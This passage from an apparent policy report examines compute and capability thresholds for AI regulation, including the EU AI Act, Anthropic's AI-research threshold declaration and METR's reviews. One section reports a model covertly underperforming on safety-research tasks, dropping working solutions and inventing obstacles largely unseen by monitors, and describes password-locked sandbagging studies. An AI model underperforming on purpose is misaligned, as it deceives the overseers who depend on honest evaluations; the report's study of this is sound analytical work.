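Part of her evidence was that small models were overtaking much larger ones. Llama 3 8B, released in April 2024, outperformed Falcon 180B, which had come out seven months earlier with more than twenty times as many parameters. This is weaker evidence against compute thresholds than it seems, because Meta made up for the smaller size with more data. By the 6 × P × D formula, Llama 3 8B took 7.2 × 10²³ operations, and Falcon 180B, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, took about 3.8 × 10²⁴, roughly five times as many. That is still a large difference for models released so close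 together, and it supports her broader point about better methods and data.

She also pointed to improvements that add very little to training compute. For example, a developer can give a finished model a search engine or have it work through a problem step by step. The scaling laws predict a model's average error on text much better than they predict whether it can do a particular dangerous task.

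Hooker didn't propose abandoning compute. If governments insisted on using it, she wanted them to adjust the threshold to the distribution of new models each year, for instance to cover the top few percent, and to combine it with other measures of risk.

Her disagreement with Heim and Koessler is narrower than the papers' titles suggest, since they also expected a compute threshold to need updating and supplementary tests. They disagree about whether the threshold catches enough of the dangerous models to be worth having, and how quickly that changes. Both papers predate the release of the first reasoning models, and there is now much more evidence on both questions.

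### What better algorithms do to a fixed line

Developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that efficiency improves about threefold a year, based on the cost of running models at a given level of performance. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews published estimates and also finds severalfold yearly gains for the main phase of training.

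If compute needs fall threefold each year, a capability that first takes 10²⁵ operations will take 10²⁴ about two years later. If that rate had applied in 2023, a developer could have matched GPT-4 with less than 10²⁵ operations roughly eight months after its release, around the time the EU's negotiators settled on that threshold.

MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a much higher estimate. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is an American nonprofit concerned with the dangers of superintelligent AI. The analysis tracks the least compute that any model has needed to reach a given test score. If that compute fell 60-fold each year, a tenfold reduction would take less than seven months.

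The two rates needn't contradict each other, because a developer catching up with an existing capability can learn from competitors' outputs and published methods, which a developer at the frontier can't do. But MIRI's headline figure depends on subjective weights for different capability levels, and test scores can improve faster than practical ability, so the figure is better as a high estimate than as the likely rate.

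There is also evidence that small developers benefit less than these averages imply. An earlier study estimated a 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested the main innovations on small models and could account for less than a tenfold gain. They estimated that innovations they hadn't tested added less than another tenfold gain, for a total of less than 100-fold. Much of the remainder seems to come from methods that bring large gains only with a lot of compute, such as the transformer design that modern language models use. This strengthens the case for a threshold, because a group with little compute would miss much of the progress.

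Even so, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations today is far more capable than one trained with the same number in 2023. A regulator worried about one fixed danger, such as help with making a biological weapon, would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover models that pose it. Epoch AI points out that, if progress is fast enough, people who couldn't have trained such a model at first could soon afford to.

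### Compute spent after training

Reasoning models released since September 2024 write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Letting them work longer often improves their answers, but the extra compute doesn't count toward their training total. Developers call it inference compute, because inference means running a finished model.

According to *Beyond Training* (2026), every existing compute threshold triggers duties based on training alone, not inference. It argues that the thresholds still work as a preliminary screen but don't govern what happens after training. This is close to what Heim and Koessler originally proposed, but inference now leaves a larger gap in the screen than it did in 2024. A model that is harmless in a quick conversation can be far more capable when a company runs thousands of copies of it on one problem for days.

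Such heavy use is getting easier. *The Price of Progress* finds that the price of a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of five to ten each year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in November 2026 that the capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while overall computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

OpenAI used less compute to train GPT-5 than the older GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on improving the model after the initial training run, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. A regulator ranking the two by training compute would have placed the newer model lower. Epoch expected the drop to be temporary, since developers would eventually learn to use more compute in the later stages too. It also noted that GPT-5 probably took more compute overall when experiments are included, but the EU's count leaves most of those out.

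A threshold for inference compute would be hard to write. Inference compute depends on how much customers use the model, and a popular chatbot that answers simple questions can use more than a few agents doing something dangerous. A limit on compute per task might work better, but only whoever runs the model could measure it, and anyone with enough chips could run an open-weight model.

### How many models are over each line

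The compute used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026. At that rate, it rises from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ in about 17 months, and a threshold that first covered only a few leading models soon covers many ordinary ones.

By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 publicly known models trained with at least 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that it couldn't rule out. Only nine of the 33 had high-precision estimates. Of the 25 with any numerical estimate, two were above 10²⁶ FLOP: xAI's Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10²⁶, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, at a speculative 1.5 × 10²⁶.

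Figures for later dates are mainly projections. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) extrapolates trends in spending, hardware and the number of new models to predict how many models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP.

| Scenario | Models over 10²⁶ by 2027 | Models over 10²⁶ by 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative: spending levels off | About 10 | 61 |
| Median: past trends continue | About 30 | 235 |
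| Aggressive: spending accelerates and spreads | About 80 | 528 |

These figures cover notable models and count each large training run once, however many versions the developer makes from it. The median scenario assumes the compute used in the largest runs grows by a factor of 4.6 each year, slightly below the long-run trend Epoch reported in November 2026.

Leading developers publish few details, so it is hard to check whether the projection is on course. The largest known training run listed by Epoch AI is still that of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶. Developers have probably carried out larger runs since then that no one outside the companies can count.

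The growing numbers have put pressure on the EU to raise its threshold. In 2025, France and Germany wanted it raised to reduce the burden on their own companies, and experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*). The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without reopening the whole law. By April 2026 it hadn't committed to doing so, although observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months (Bertuzzi, 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*).

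Raising the threshold to 10²⁶ would let the Commission concentrate on fewer models. It would also exempt Llama 3.1 405B and most of the others on Epoch's 2025 list from the presumption, although they are at least as capable as the models that worried the EU's negotiators in 2023. Whether the threshold should rise depends on its purpose. If it is meant to find new and poorly understood capabilities, it should rise as frontier models use more compute. But a higher threshold would miss more models if the aim is to catch every one that can do some particular harm, and even a fixed threshold would miss more of them as better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability.

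The AI Act's definition of systemic risk fits the first purpose better, because it refers to the most advanced models of the day. That makes a higher threshold defensible, especially since the Commission could still designate dangerous models below it. But the Commission would have to find those models without relying on developers' compute estimates.

California's law requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a large frontier developer. The legislature would have to make any change.

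## Setting and applying a capability threshold for AI

Training compute gives a rough idea of how powerful a model might be, while a capability threshold depends on what the model can do. AI companies wrote the first capability thresholds in voluntary frameworks that commit them to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a stated level of ability. Lawmakers have since begun to borrow the idea.

The companies follow much the same procedure. They name a harm, state the ability that would enable it, and choose tests for that ability. They then decide which test result triggers safeguards, with some margin for error, and what those safeguards are.

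### Naming the harm and the ability

According to The Decoder, OpenAI tracks a danger in this way only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement meet all five criteria. Less well understood dangers go into a separate research category. The criteria keep the framework practical, but a serious danger that nobody knows how to measure gets no threshold.

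The next step is to describe the ability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has a threshold for models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* rates a model High for cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations," for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's September 2025 *Frontier Safety Framework* has a level for models that help with major cyberattacks enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale."

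Google's wording comes closest to describing the harm, so someone still has to work out what a model would need to do to cause it. Anthropic's wording is easier to test, because a tester can recruit people with a science degree and see how far they get on a harmless substitute for the real task.

Testers need a baseline to judge how much a model helps. Anthropic's higher weapons threshold concerns new weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19, and its baseline is a world where the best AI dates from 2023. The baseline for OpenAI's biological threshold is the tools available in 2021. Without a fixed date, a company could compare each model with the previous one, and many small increases could add up to a large danger without any model crossing the threshold.

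### How much risk is too much

A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung explain that a company can work backward from this limit to the AI capability that would push risk above it. That capability becomes the capability threshold, which doesn't itself specify how much risk is acceptable.

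Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose a society will accept at most a 1 in 1,000 chance a year of a catastrophic attack that succeeds only because of a model. Ten groups a year attempt such an attack, and without the model each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. The most the model may add to each group's chance is

0.001 / 10 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000

That would raise each group's chance to 11 in 100,000, so a model reaches the capability threshold if it makes success eleven times as likely. If 100 groups try instead of ten, the most a model may add to each group's chance falls to 1 in 100,000, and a model that doubles the chance reaches the threshold.

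Nobody knows the real number of attempts nearly this precisely. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung considered risk estimates too unreliable to be the direct basis for deciding whether to release a model. They recommended that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. The three companies publish no such calculation for the thresholds quoted above, so outsiders can't tell how much risk each company accepts.

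### Tests, margins and safeguards

No company can safely test whether a model enables a catastrophe, so testers use substitutes such as exam questions, hacking exercises, and trials that compare people working with and without the model. If a model fails an easy test, the company can usually rule out the danger. A pass is harder to interpret, since a model may answer questions about a task without being able to guide someone through it.

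Scores can also rise quickly. On a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable system, GPT-5 scored 27 percent in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76 percent three months later, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

Companies therefore try to act before a model clearly crosses a threshold. Under the 2025 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic could deploy a model with the lighter safeguards only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. A model that had passed a threshold needed the stronger safeguards before deployment. In May 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 the stronger safeguards because it couldn't rule out that the model had crossed a weapons threshold. Google DeepMind sets lower "alert thresholds" on its tests. Gemini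 2.5 Pro reached one for cyberattacks in 2025, and in response the company tested more often and sped up its work on safeguards.

In December 2025 OpenAI began planning as though every new model could reach its High level for cybersecurity. It rated GPT-5.6 Sol and other models as High, and has since announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in a newer one. OpenAI requires safeguards for a High model only before deployment, but for a Critical model it also requires them during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

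A margin has to cover the progress a developer expects before its next assessment. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, measures progress by time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated that it doubles about every 3.6 months. Over t months it therefore grows by a factor of

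2^(t/3.6)

Anthropic publishes a report on its models' risks every three to six months. The time horizon grows about 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six. Anthropic partly makes up for the gap between reports by publishing a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks.

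The safeguards vary with the danger. For its lower weapons threshold, Anthropic commits to blocking dangerous requests with filters, rewarding people who find ways around the filters, and securing the model's parameters against theft.

### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated research

Anthropic also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. The danger is indirect, because if models improve much faster, all the other dangers could arrive before anyone is ready. This threshold has the best public record of how a company applied a capability threshold, because Anthropic declared on November 10, 2026 that it had been met.

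Anthropic considers the threshold met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically. For the acceleration to count as dramatic, Anthropic must "observe or expect" capabilities to improve at twice the fastest rate it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the work. It must also be plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.

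AI progress compounds, so doubling its rate means squaring the yearly gain. In Anthropic's example, training compute and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year:

normal year: 3 × 3 = 9
year at double the rate: 9 × 9 = 81

If compute still only triples, better algorithms have to supply the remaining factor of 27 (81 / 3), which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one year.

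Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that researchers' own work has to speed up even more, because they need computing power to test their ideas and AI doesn't give them more of it. If labor and computing power matter equally, labor has to speed up by the square of the desired gain, so two to three times the algorithmic progress requires four to nine times the labor. Cotra puts the current figure at perhaps ten, because the easiest ideas run out sooner when research goes faster.

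Doubling researchers' productivity is therefore far from enough to meet the threshold. The first wording of the rule, in February 2026, could mean either kind of doubling, and Anthropic clarified it after readers pointed this out.

#### The earlier reports

METR had already criticized Anthropic's February 2026 risk report for its evidence on this danger, which came partly from a survey of Anthropic's staff about how they used its models. In its review that May, METR (2026) concluded that the survey was weak evidence because it was small and its questions were too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no." METR also thought the report overlooked the possibility of a large speed-up before full automation. It agreed that the models posed very little risk of this kind, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

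In its public risk report in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it at less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version, which METR read, was less definite. Its central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators.

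In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of mid-July was low. But it complained that Anthropic's report had understated the acceleration, and found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. The complaint is fair, because the gap between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, and writing "about 2" would have shown readers that Anthropic might already be past the threshold.

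#### METR's own measurement

METR staff worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, took no payment, and published their findings on November 5. They held about fifteen interviews and saw internal data on benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), training compute and staffing, but did not test any unreleased models themselves. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) and Brinsa give the main figures. Most of these figures come from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score.

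| Estimate | Recent progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including all developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment, using all its evidence | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

These figures don't show whether the true rate is above or below 2. METR's baseline could also make the recent increase look larger, because it runs from March 2024 to October 2025 and part of that period was slow for Anthropic. Under the policy, the baseline is the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much, which could be higher than METR's.

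The result also depends on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that one could infer from the released models alone that there was a single jump and then a return to the old pace, but that the unreleased models rule this out.

It is also uncertain how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 percent of it by October, or about 0.7 of the extra 0.9 in the main estimate. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. That is close to Cotra's estimate, but METR treated the polls as very loose evidence.

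#### The declaration

On November 2, while preparing to sell shares to the public, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Four days later Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the project, argued that METR's findings showed Anthropic had already crossed it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes how Anthropic amended its filing again on November 10. The company now considered the threshold met, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed in current models.

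The day before, Anthropic had said in a safety document that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain." Zinner explains that both statements can be true because one describes a single model and the other describes where the company's research is heading.

The words "or expect" in the policy were useful because estimates ran from 1.1 to 2.9, and Anthropic could have waited a long time for a conclusive observation. Even so, if the July models crossed the threshold, as METR says they may have, the declaration came almost four months late, which is longer than METR's time horizon takes to double.

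#### What the declaration changes

Crossing this threshold doesn't require Anthropic to stop. Its plans at this level include keeping and analyzing logs of all critical development work, pursuing ambitious security projects, regularly testing its models' behavior, and having outsiders review its risk reports.

Since February 2026, Anthropic has separated what it will do itself from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it doesn't promise to follow the stricter recommendations alone. It commits to delaying development where necessary only if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a similar model. It argues that a careful company that paused alone would let the least careful ones set the pace of development. That could well be true, but every developer can make the same argument, and if they all do, none of them will stop at the threshold.

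The forecast also makes it unclear when Anthropic's duty to get an outside review begins. Anthropic must get a full review when it publishes a heavily redacted report on a model that has crossed the threshold, but the November declaration is based on future models, and Anthropic doesn't count Mythos 5.2 as having crossed it.

### Why capabilities are hard to measure

METR reported in November that the abilities relevant to AI research are "getting harder to measure." Kinniment and colleagues found that public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, up from about an hour in March 2025. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, these models usually match or beat the skilled people it tested. A useful test now has to be long, and finding out how hard it is requires paying experts to spend days on it.

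Comparing people with and without AI has also become difficult. METR (2026) found that its trials of how much AI speeds up software developers were becoming unreliable because participants avoided working without AI.

Tests with checkable answers can also make a model look better than it is. When METR (2025) gave an AI agent a small set of real software tasks, the agent's code often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed human review.

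#### Results depend on the testers' effort

A tester who just asks a question may see much less ability than one who gives the model tools, better instructions and many attempts. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the additions they studied improved benchmark results as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some as much as a twentyfold increase. When an addition involved further training, that training typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training.

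A model can therefore score below a threshold in the company's tests and rise above it after release, without any change to the model itself. Companies also have an incentive not to try too hard to draw out a model's full abilities in testing, because a high score means they need expensive safeguards.

#### Models that do worse than they can

A capable model can score low even when the tester is diligent. For example, OpenAI staff noticed the company's GPT-6 Astra model abandoning solutions that worked and inventing obstacles. *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks with different descriptions of their purpose. The model completed about 16 percent of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as research on AI capabilities, but only about 10 percent when it presented the work as safety research.

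The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. Astra's gap grew during reinforcement learning and was associated with ethical doubts about the tasks, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. Its monitoring systems mostly missed the behavior.

The experiment used research tasks, not tests for a capability threshold, so it doesn't show that Astra hid a dangerous ability. But if a company had set a trigger at 13 percent on those tasks, whether the model crossed it would have depended only on the description. A model could easily have ethical doubts about tests for dangerous abilities.

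### Margins, outside evaluators and forecasts

The simplest answer to these problems is a wider safety margin. A company can assume that users will get more out of a model than its testers did, and set the trigger lower. This works well if the testers' shortfall is fairly predictable, but less well when a model underperforms for unknown reasons, since nobody knows how wide the margin should be.

Testers can also train the model briefly on the task before they score it. Ryan Greenblatt, Fabien Roger and colleagues tried this in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), using models they had trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contained a password. A few good demonstrations of the task were often enough to recover the ability. Good demonstrations are harder to get once models outperform the available experts.

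#### Outside evaluators

An outside evaluator has less reason to want a low score than the developer does, but its findings are limited by the access it gets. When METR tested GPT-5, OpenAI answered a checklist about how it had trained and monitored the model, which made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading.

The terms of a review can be much weaker. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed a different part of Anthropic's August report. The reviewers worked only from the report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review, though it did neither. They thought the risk was probably low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited, but called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

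For the study of AI-accelerated research, METR had access to far more evidence but could publish less of it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That reason is plausible, since the danger in question is faster progress, but readers still have to trust METR's judgment on a question about which its own staff did not all agree. Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena the full report, which would let lawmakers check the evidence without giving it to competitors.

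#### Triggers on forecasts

A developer could also base its trigger on something it can measure before a model is finished. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November that companies use pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each company would adopt a series of limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone.

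Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4 by publishing his company's loss figures. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems. A company could therefore stay within a loss limit while its models became much better at the research the limit was meant to slow. A loss limit would need capability tests alongside it, and those tests would bring back the problems of measuring capabilities.

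### Capability tests in law

Existing laws use capabilities more loosely than the companies do. Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The Act lists seven criteria for this decision: the number of parameters, the training data, the training compute, the kinds of input and output, the results of capability tests, the model's reach in the EU market, and the number of registered users.

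Only the criterion on test results is mainly about what the model can do. It covers how many tasks a model can perform without further training, how easily it learns new ones, how independently it works, and which tools it can use, but the Act sets no pass mark for any of them. The Act does set a number for market reach, presuming a high impact if at least 10,000 registered businesses in the EU have access to the model. Because there is no pass mark for capability, the Commission can respond to a dangerous small model, but the developer can't work out in advance whether the Commission will designate it. A developer that disagrees with a designation can ask for a reassessment after six months.

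The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, published in 2025, is closer to the companies' procedure. Developers that sign it must define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities, include a safety margin, and test thoroughly enough to draw out the capabilities that a realistic attacker could.

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish the thresholds they use to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but lets them choose those thresholds. The law makes it harder for developers to abandon their thresholds quietly, but they can comply even if the thresholds are weak.

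#### The federal proposals

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None of the proposals would override stronger state laws. None was law on December 4, 2026.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would leave more to the regulator's judgment of each model. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, which would put the burden on the developer. But a release rule comes late for a danger like AI-accelerated research, which arises inside the company.

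The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, deals with this better by placing government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see unreleased models and the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment. The draft would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties, which would give companies a reason to test thoroughly even where no threshold applies. Most of its measures would start only after 18 months, during which the time horizon would grow about 32-fold at METR's current rate.

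The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. A regulator would then need an official measure of growth. METR's estimates for a single company ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on the method, so developers would have good reason to dispute the regulator's choice of method.

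## Comparing amount, compute and capability as thresholds

If a regulator picked an official measure of AI growth, it would be doing what the IAEA did when it chose one calculation for radioactive sources and recommended it to every country. That calculation still works for cesium and cobalt more than twenty years later. AI changes much faster, so it is worth separating the features of the radioactive tiers that depend on physics from those that are just good regulatory practice.

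### Published comparisons of AI with nuclear regulation

Many comparisons of AI with nuclear technology exist, but they mostly concern weapons and power plants. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear field. These works cover the early history of the atomic bomb, strategy between rival states, international agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Tiers for radioactive sources are not among these topics, so the point-by-point comparison below is this report's own.

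The works on domestic safety come closest. By Hatz's account, Wasil and colleagues want AI developers to show that their risks are below thresholds set in advance, as nuclear safety regulators require. Other works study the NRC as a possible model for an AI regulator. But these works' main precedent is the nuclear power plant. Regulators examine every plant closely, so the precedent offers little help in deciding whom to leave alone, which is much of what the tiers for radioactive sources do.

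Supporters of the nuclear comparison often liken training a model to enriching uranium. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Sastry and colleagues compare an AI chip to a centrifuge and a data center to an enrichment plant. They note that nuclear regulators already use export controls, inspections, remote monitoring and serial numbers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* makes the same comparison, on the grounds that chips and uranium are both hard to produce and governments could regulate both.

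Several critics reject the IAEA as a model for governing AI. Hatz reports that Stewart's *Why the IAEA model may not be best for regulating artificial intelligence* (2023) objects partly because AI is digital and hard to detect. Afina and Lewis's *The nuclear governance model won’t work for AI* (2023) describes AI and nuclear technology as very different. Kevin Klyman and Raphael Piliero, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), accept that both need finite physical inputs but find them "more different than alike." The main objection in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* is that AI is a general-purpose technology.

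That last objection is weaker against source tiers than against weapons treaties. Cesium-137 also has many uses, from tank gauges to cancer therapy, and the IAEA adjusts a source's category according to its use. The objection about detection applies in full. The Peace Research Center Prague notes that inspectors can quantify and monitor nuclear material, while AI's data and algorithms are more elusive. It describes computing power as the most tangible part of AI.

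Hatz thinks the comparison can be useful even where it fails, because we can learn from why a successful nuclear policy would not work for AI.

### The comparison point by point

| Question | Activity of a source | Training compute | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a known calculation connect it to harm? | Yes, the D value, though it could be off by a factor of ten or more | No | No, but it is closer to harm than compute is |
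| Can a regulator know it beforehand? | Yes, from the order or the label | Roughly, from the developer's plans | Only as a forecast |
| Can others check it? | Yes, with a detector | From chip and cloud records, but not from the model | Yes, if the developer gives them access |
| Does the hazard per unit stay fixed? | Yes, for each radionuclide | No, it rises as methods improve | Not entirely, since it depends on tools and on society's defenses |
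| Do separate amounts add up? | Yes, as fractions of a threshold | Only partly | No |
| Can the subject of the test affect the result? | No | No, though the developer can | Yes |
| Who carries the duty? | The maker, the user or both | Mainly the developer | Mainly the developer |

#### The connection to harm

The radioactive tiers rest partly on judgment. The IAEA's 2005 guide calls its adjustments for how sources are used "necessarily subjective" and says the same of the boundaries between categories. But the regulator starts from a rough estimate of how much cesium can maim someone, and nobody has a comparable estimate for FLOP.

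Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung explain in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that a model's capabilities are an imperfect guide to risk, and that training compute is a less direct one. They conclude that a regulator should not use compute to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. Institute for Law & AI's *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* likewise treats a compute threshold as a trigger for scrutiny. The D value has a larger role in security rules, where a quantity above ten times D requires background checks and alarms without any further finding of danger.

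#### Measuring and checking

Activity is a physical property of a radioactive source, so an inspector who finds an unlabeled capsule can usually identify the radionuclide from its radiation and estimate how much there is. Training compute is part of a model's history. An inspector who has only the finished model can count its parameters, but not the training tokens or the failed attempts.

The evidence is therefore in the records of the developer and its suppliers. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research center, suggest comparing a developer's compute estimate based on parameters and tokens with its estimate based on hardware. They also discuss protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. A cloud company could confirm how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's secrets.

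Few enough companies are involved to make this practical. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that because computing technology is concentrated, fewer players would have to agree to a verification system. It compares such a system to checks by private companies in other industries, such as airlines that verify passenger lists. But AI chips give off no signal like the radiation that lets customs officers detect smuggled cesium, as *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges.

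Capability is the hardest of the three to know in advance, which is the best reason for using compute at all.

#### Hazard per unit

A table of D values works because every becquerel of cesium-137 is the same, but the operations used to train an AI model differ. When lawmakers drafted the EU AI Act, pretraining, the first stage of training, took 90 to 99 percent of the compute, according to *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, a paper Epoch AI wrote with Google DeepMind staff. Developers have since put much more compute into teaching models to reason.

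Epoch's main example is OpenAI's o1-high, which was probably a version of GPT-4o with extra reasoning training and more time to work on each answer. The extra training probably took less than 10 percent as much compute as GPT-4o's pretraining. On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, the score rose from 48 to 77 percent. Epoch estimates that using the same compute for more pretraining would have made almost no difference.

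The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1-Zero improved even more. Its score on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 10 to 71 percent during reinforcement learning that took about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pretraining. A law that adds up FLOP counts each one equally, whether it was used for pretraining or reinforcement learning.

The danger of a given capability can also change. A model that finds a certain kind of software flaw becomes less dangerous once companies have fixed those flaws, and more dangerous if someone connects it to better tools. This danger changes more slowly than the capability that a given amount of compute can produce, and it is easier to track because testers can repeat the same test.

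#### Adding amounts together

A regulator might try to solve the problem of unequal operations by treating each kind of compute like a separate radionuclide, with its own threshold. The sum-of-fractions rule would then be

F₁/L₁ + F₂/L₂ ≥ 1

where F₁ and F₂ are the amounts of pretraining and reasoning training, and L₁ and L₂ are their thresholds. For cesium and cobalt this works because each source adds its own dose, whether or not the other is there. Reasoning training does little for a model with weak pretraining, so the value of F₂ depends on F₁. The formula would give a weak model with a great deal of reasoning training the same rating as a much more dangerous one with a better balance.

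Training compute can't be summed across separate models either, because ten models trained with 10²⁴ operations each are not equivalent to one trained with 10²⁵. But ten small computing clusters could together train one large model, and rules applied to each cluster separately would miss it. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, treats this kind of distributed training as one of the main ways governments could lose the ability to enforce a training limit. He suggests limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or lowering the size at which monitoring begins.

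Test scores are even less suited to being added together, because two models that each fail a task may succeed when they work together, and the sum of their separate scores would not show this.

#### Influence over the result

A cesium capsule emits the same radiation whether or not anyone is measuring it. If a person lies about the source, someone else with a detector can find out. A model cannot change its training compute, although its developer can choose methods that keep the total down, such as distillation from a larger model.

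A model can affect its own results on a capability test. OpenAI found, for example, that GPT-6 Astra did worse on tasks it identified as safety research. The rules for radioactive materials offer no guidance on this problem. Tax audits and drug tests for athletes would be better comparisons, because examiners in those fields expect some people to hide something.

#### Who carries the duty

The NRC licenses the maker of a smoke detector but not its owner, while for a cobalt therapy machine it requires both the manufacturer and the hospital to have a license.

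AI laws put nearly all duties on developers, who are practical to supervise because there are few of them and a great many possible users. Barnett notes that training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, while running it takes only a few. This arrangement weakens once a developer publishes a model, because anyone can then copy its weights (the trained parameters), which is impossible with a cesium source.

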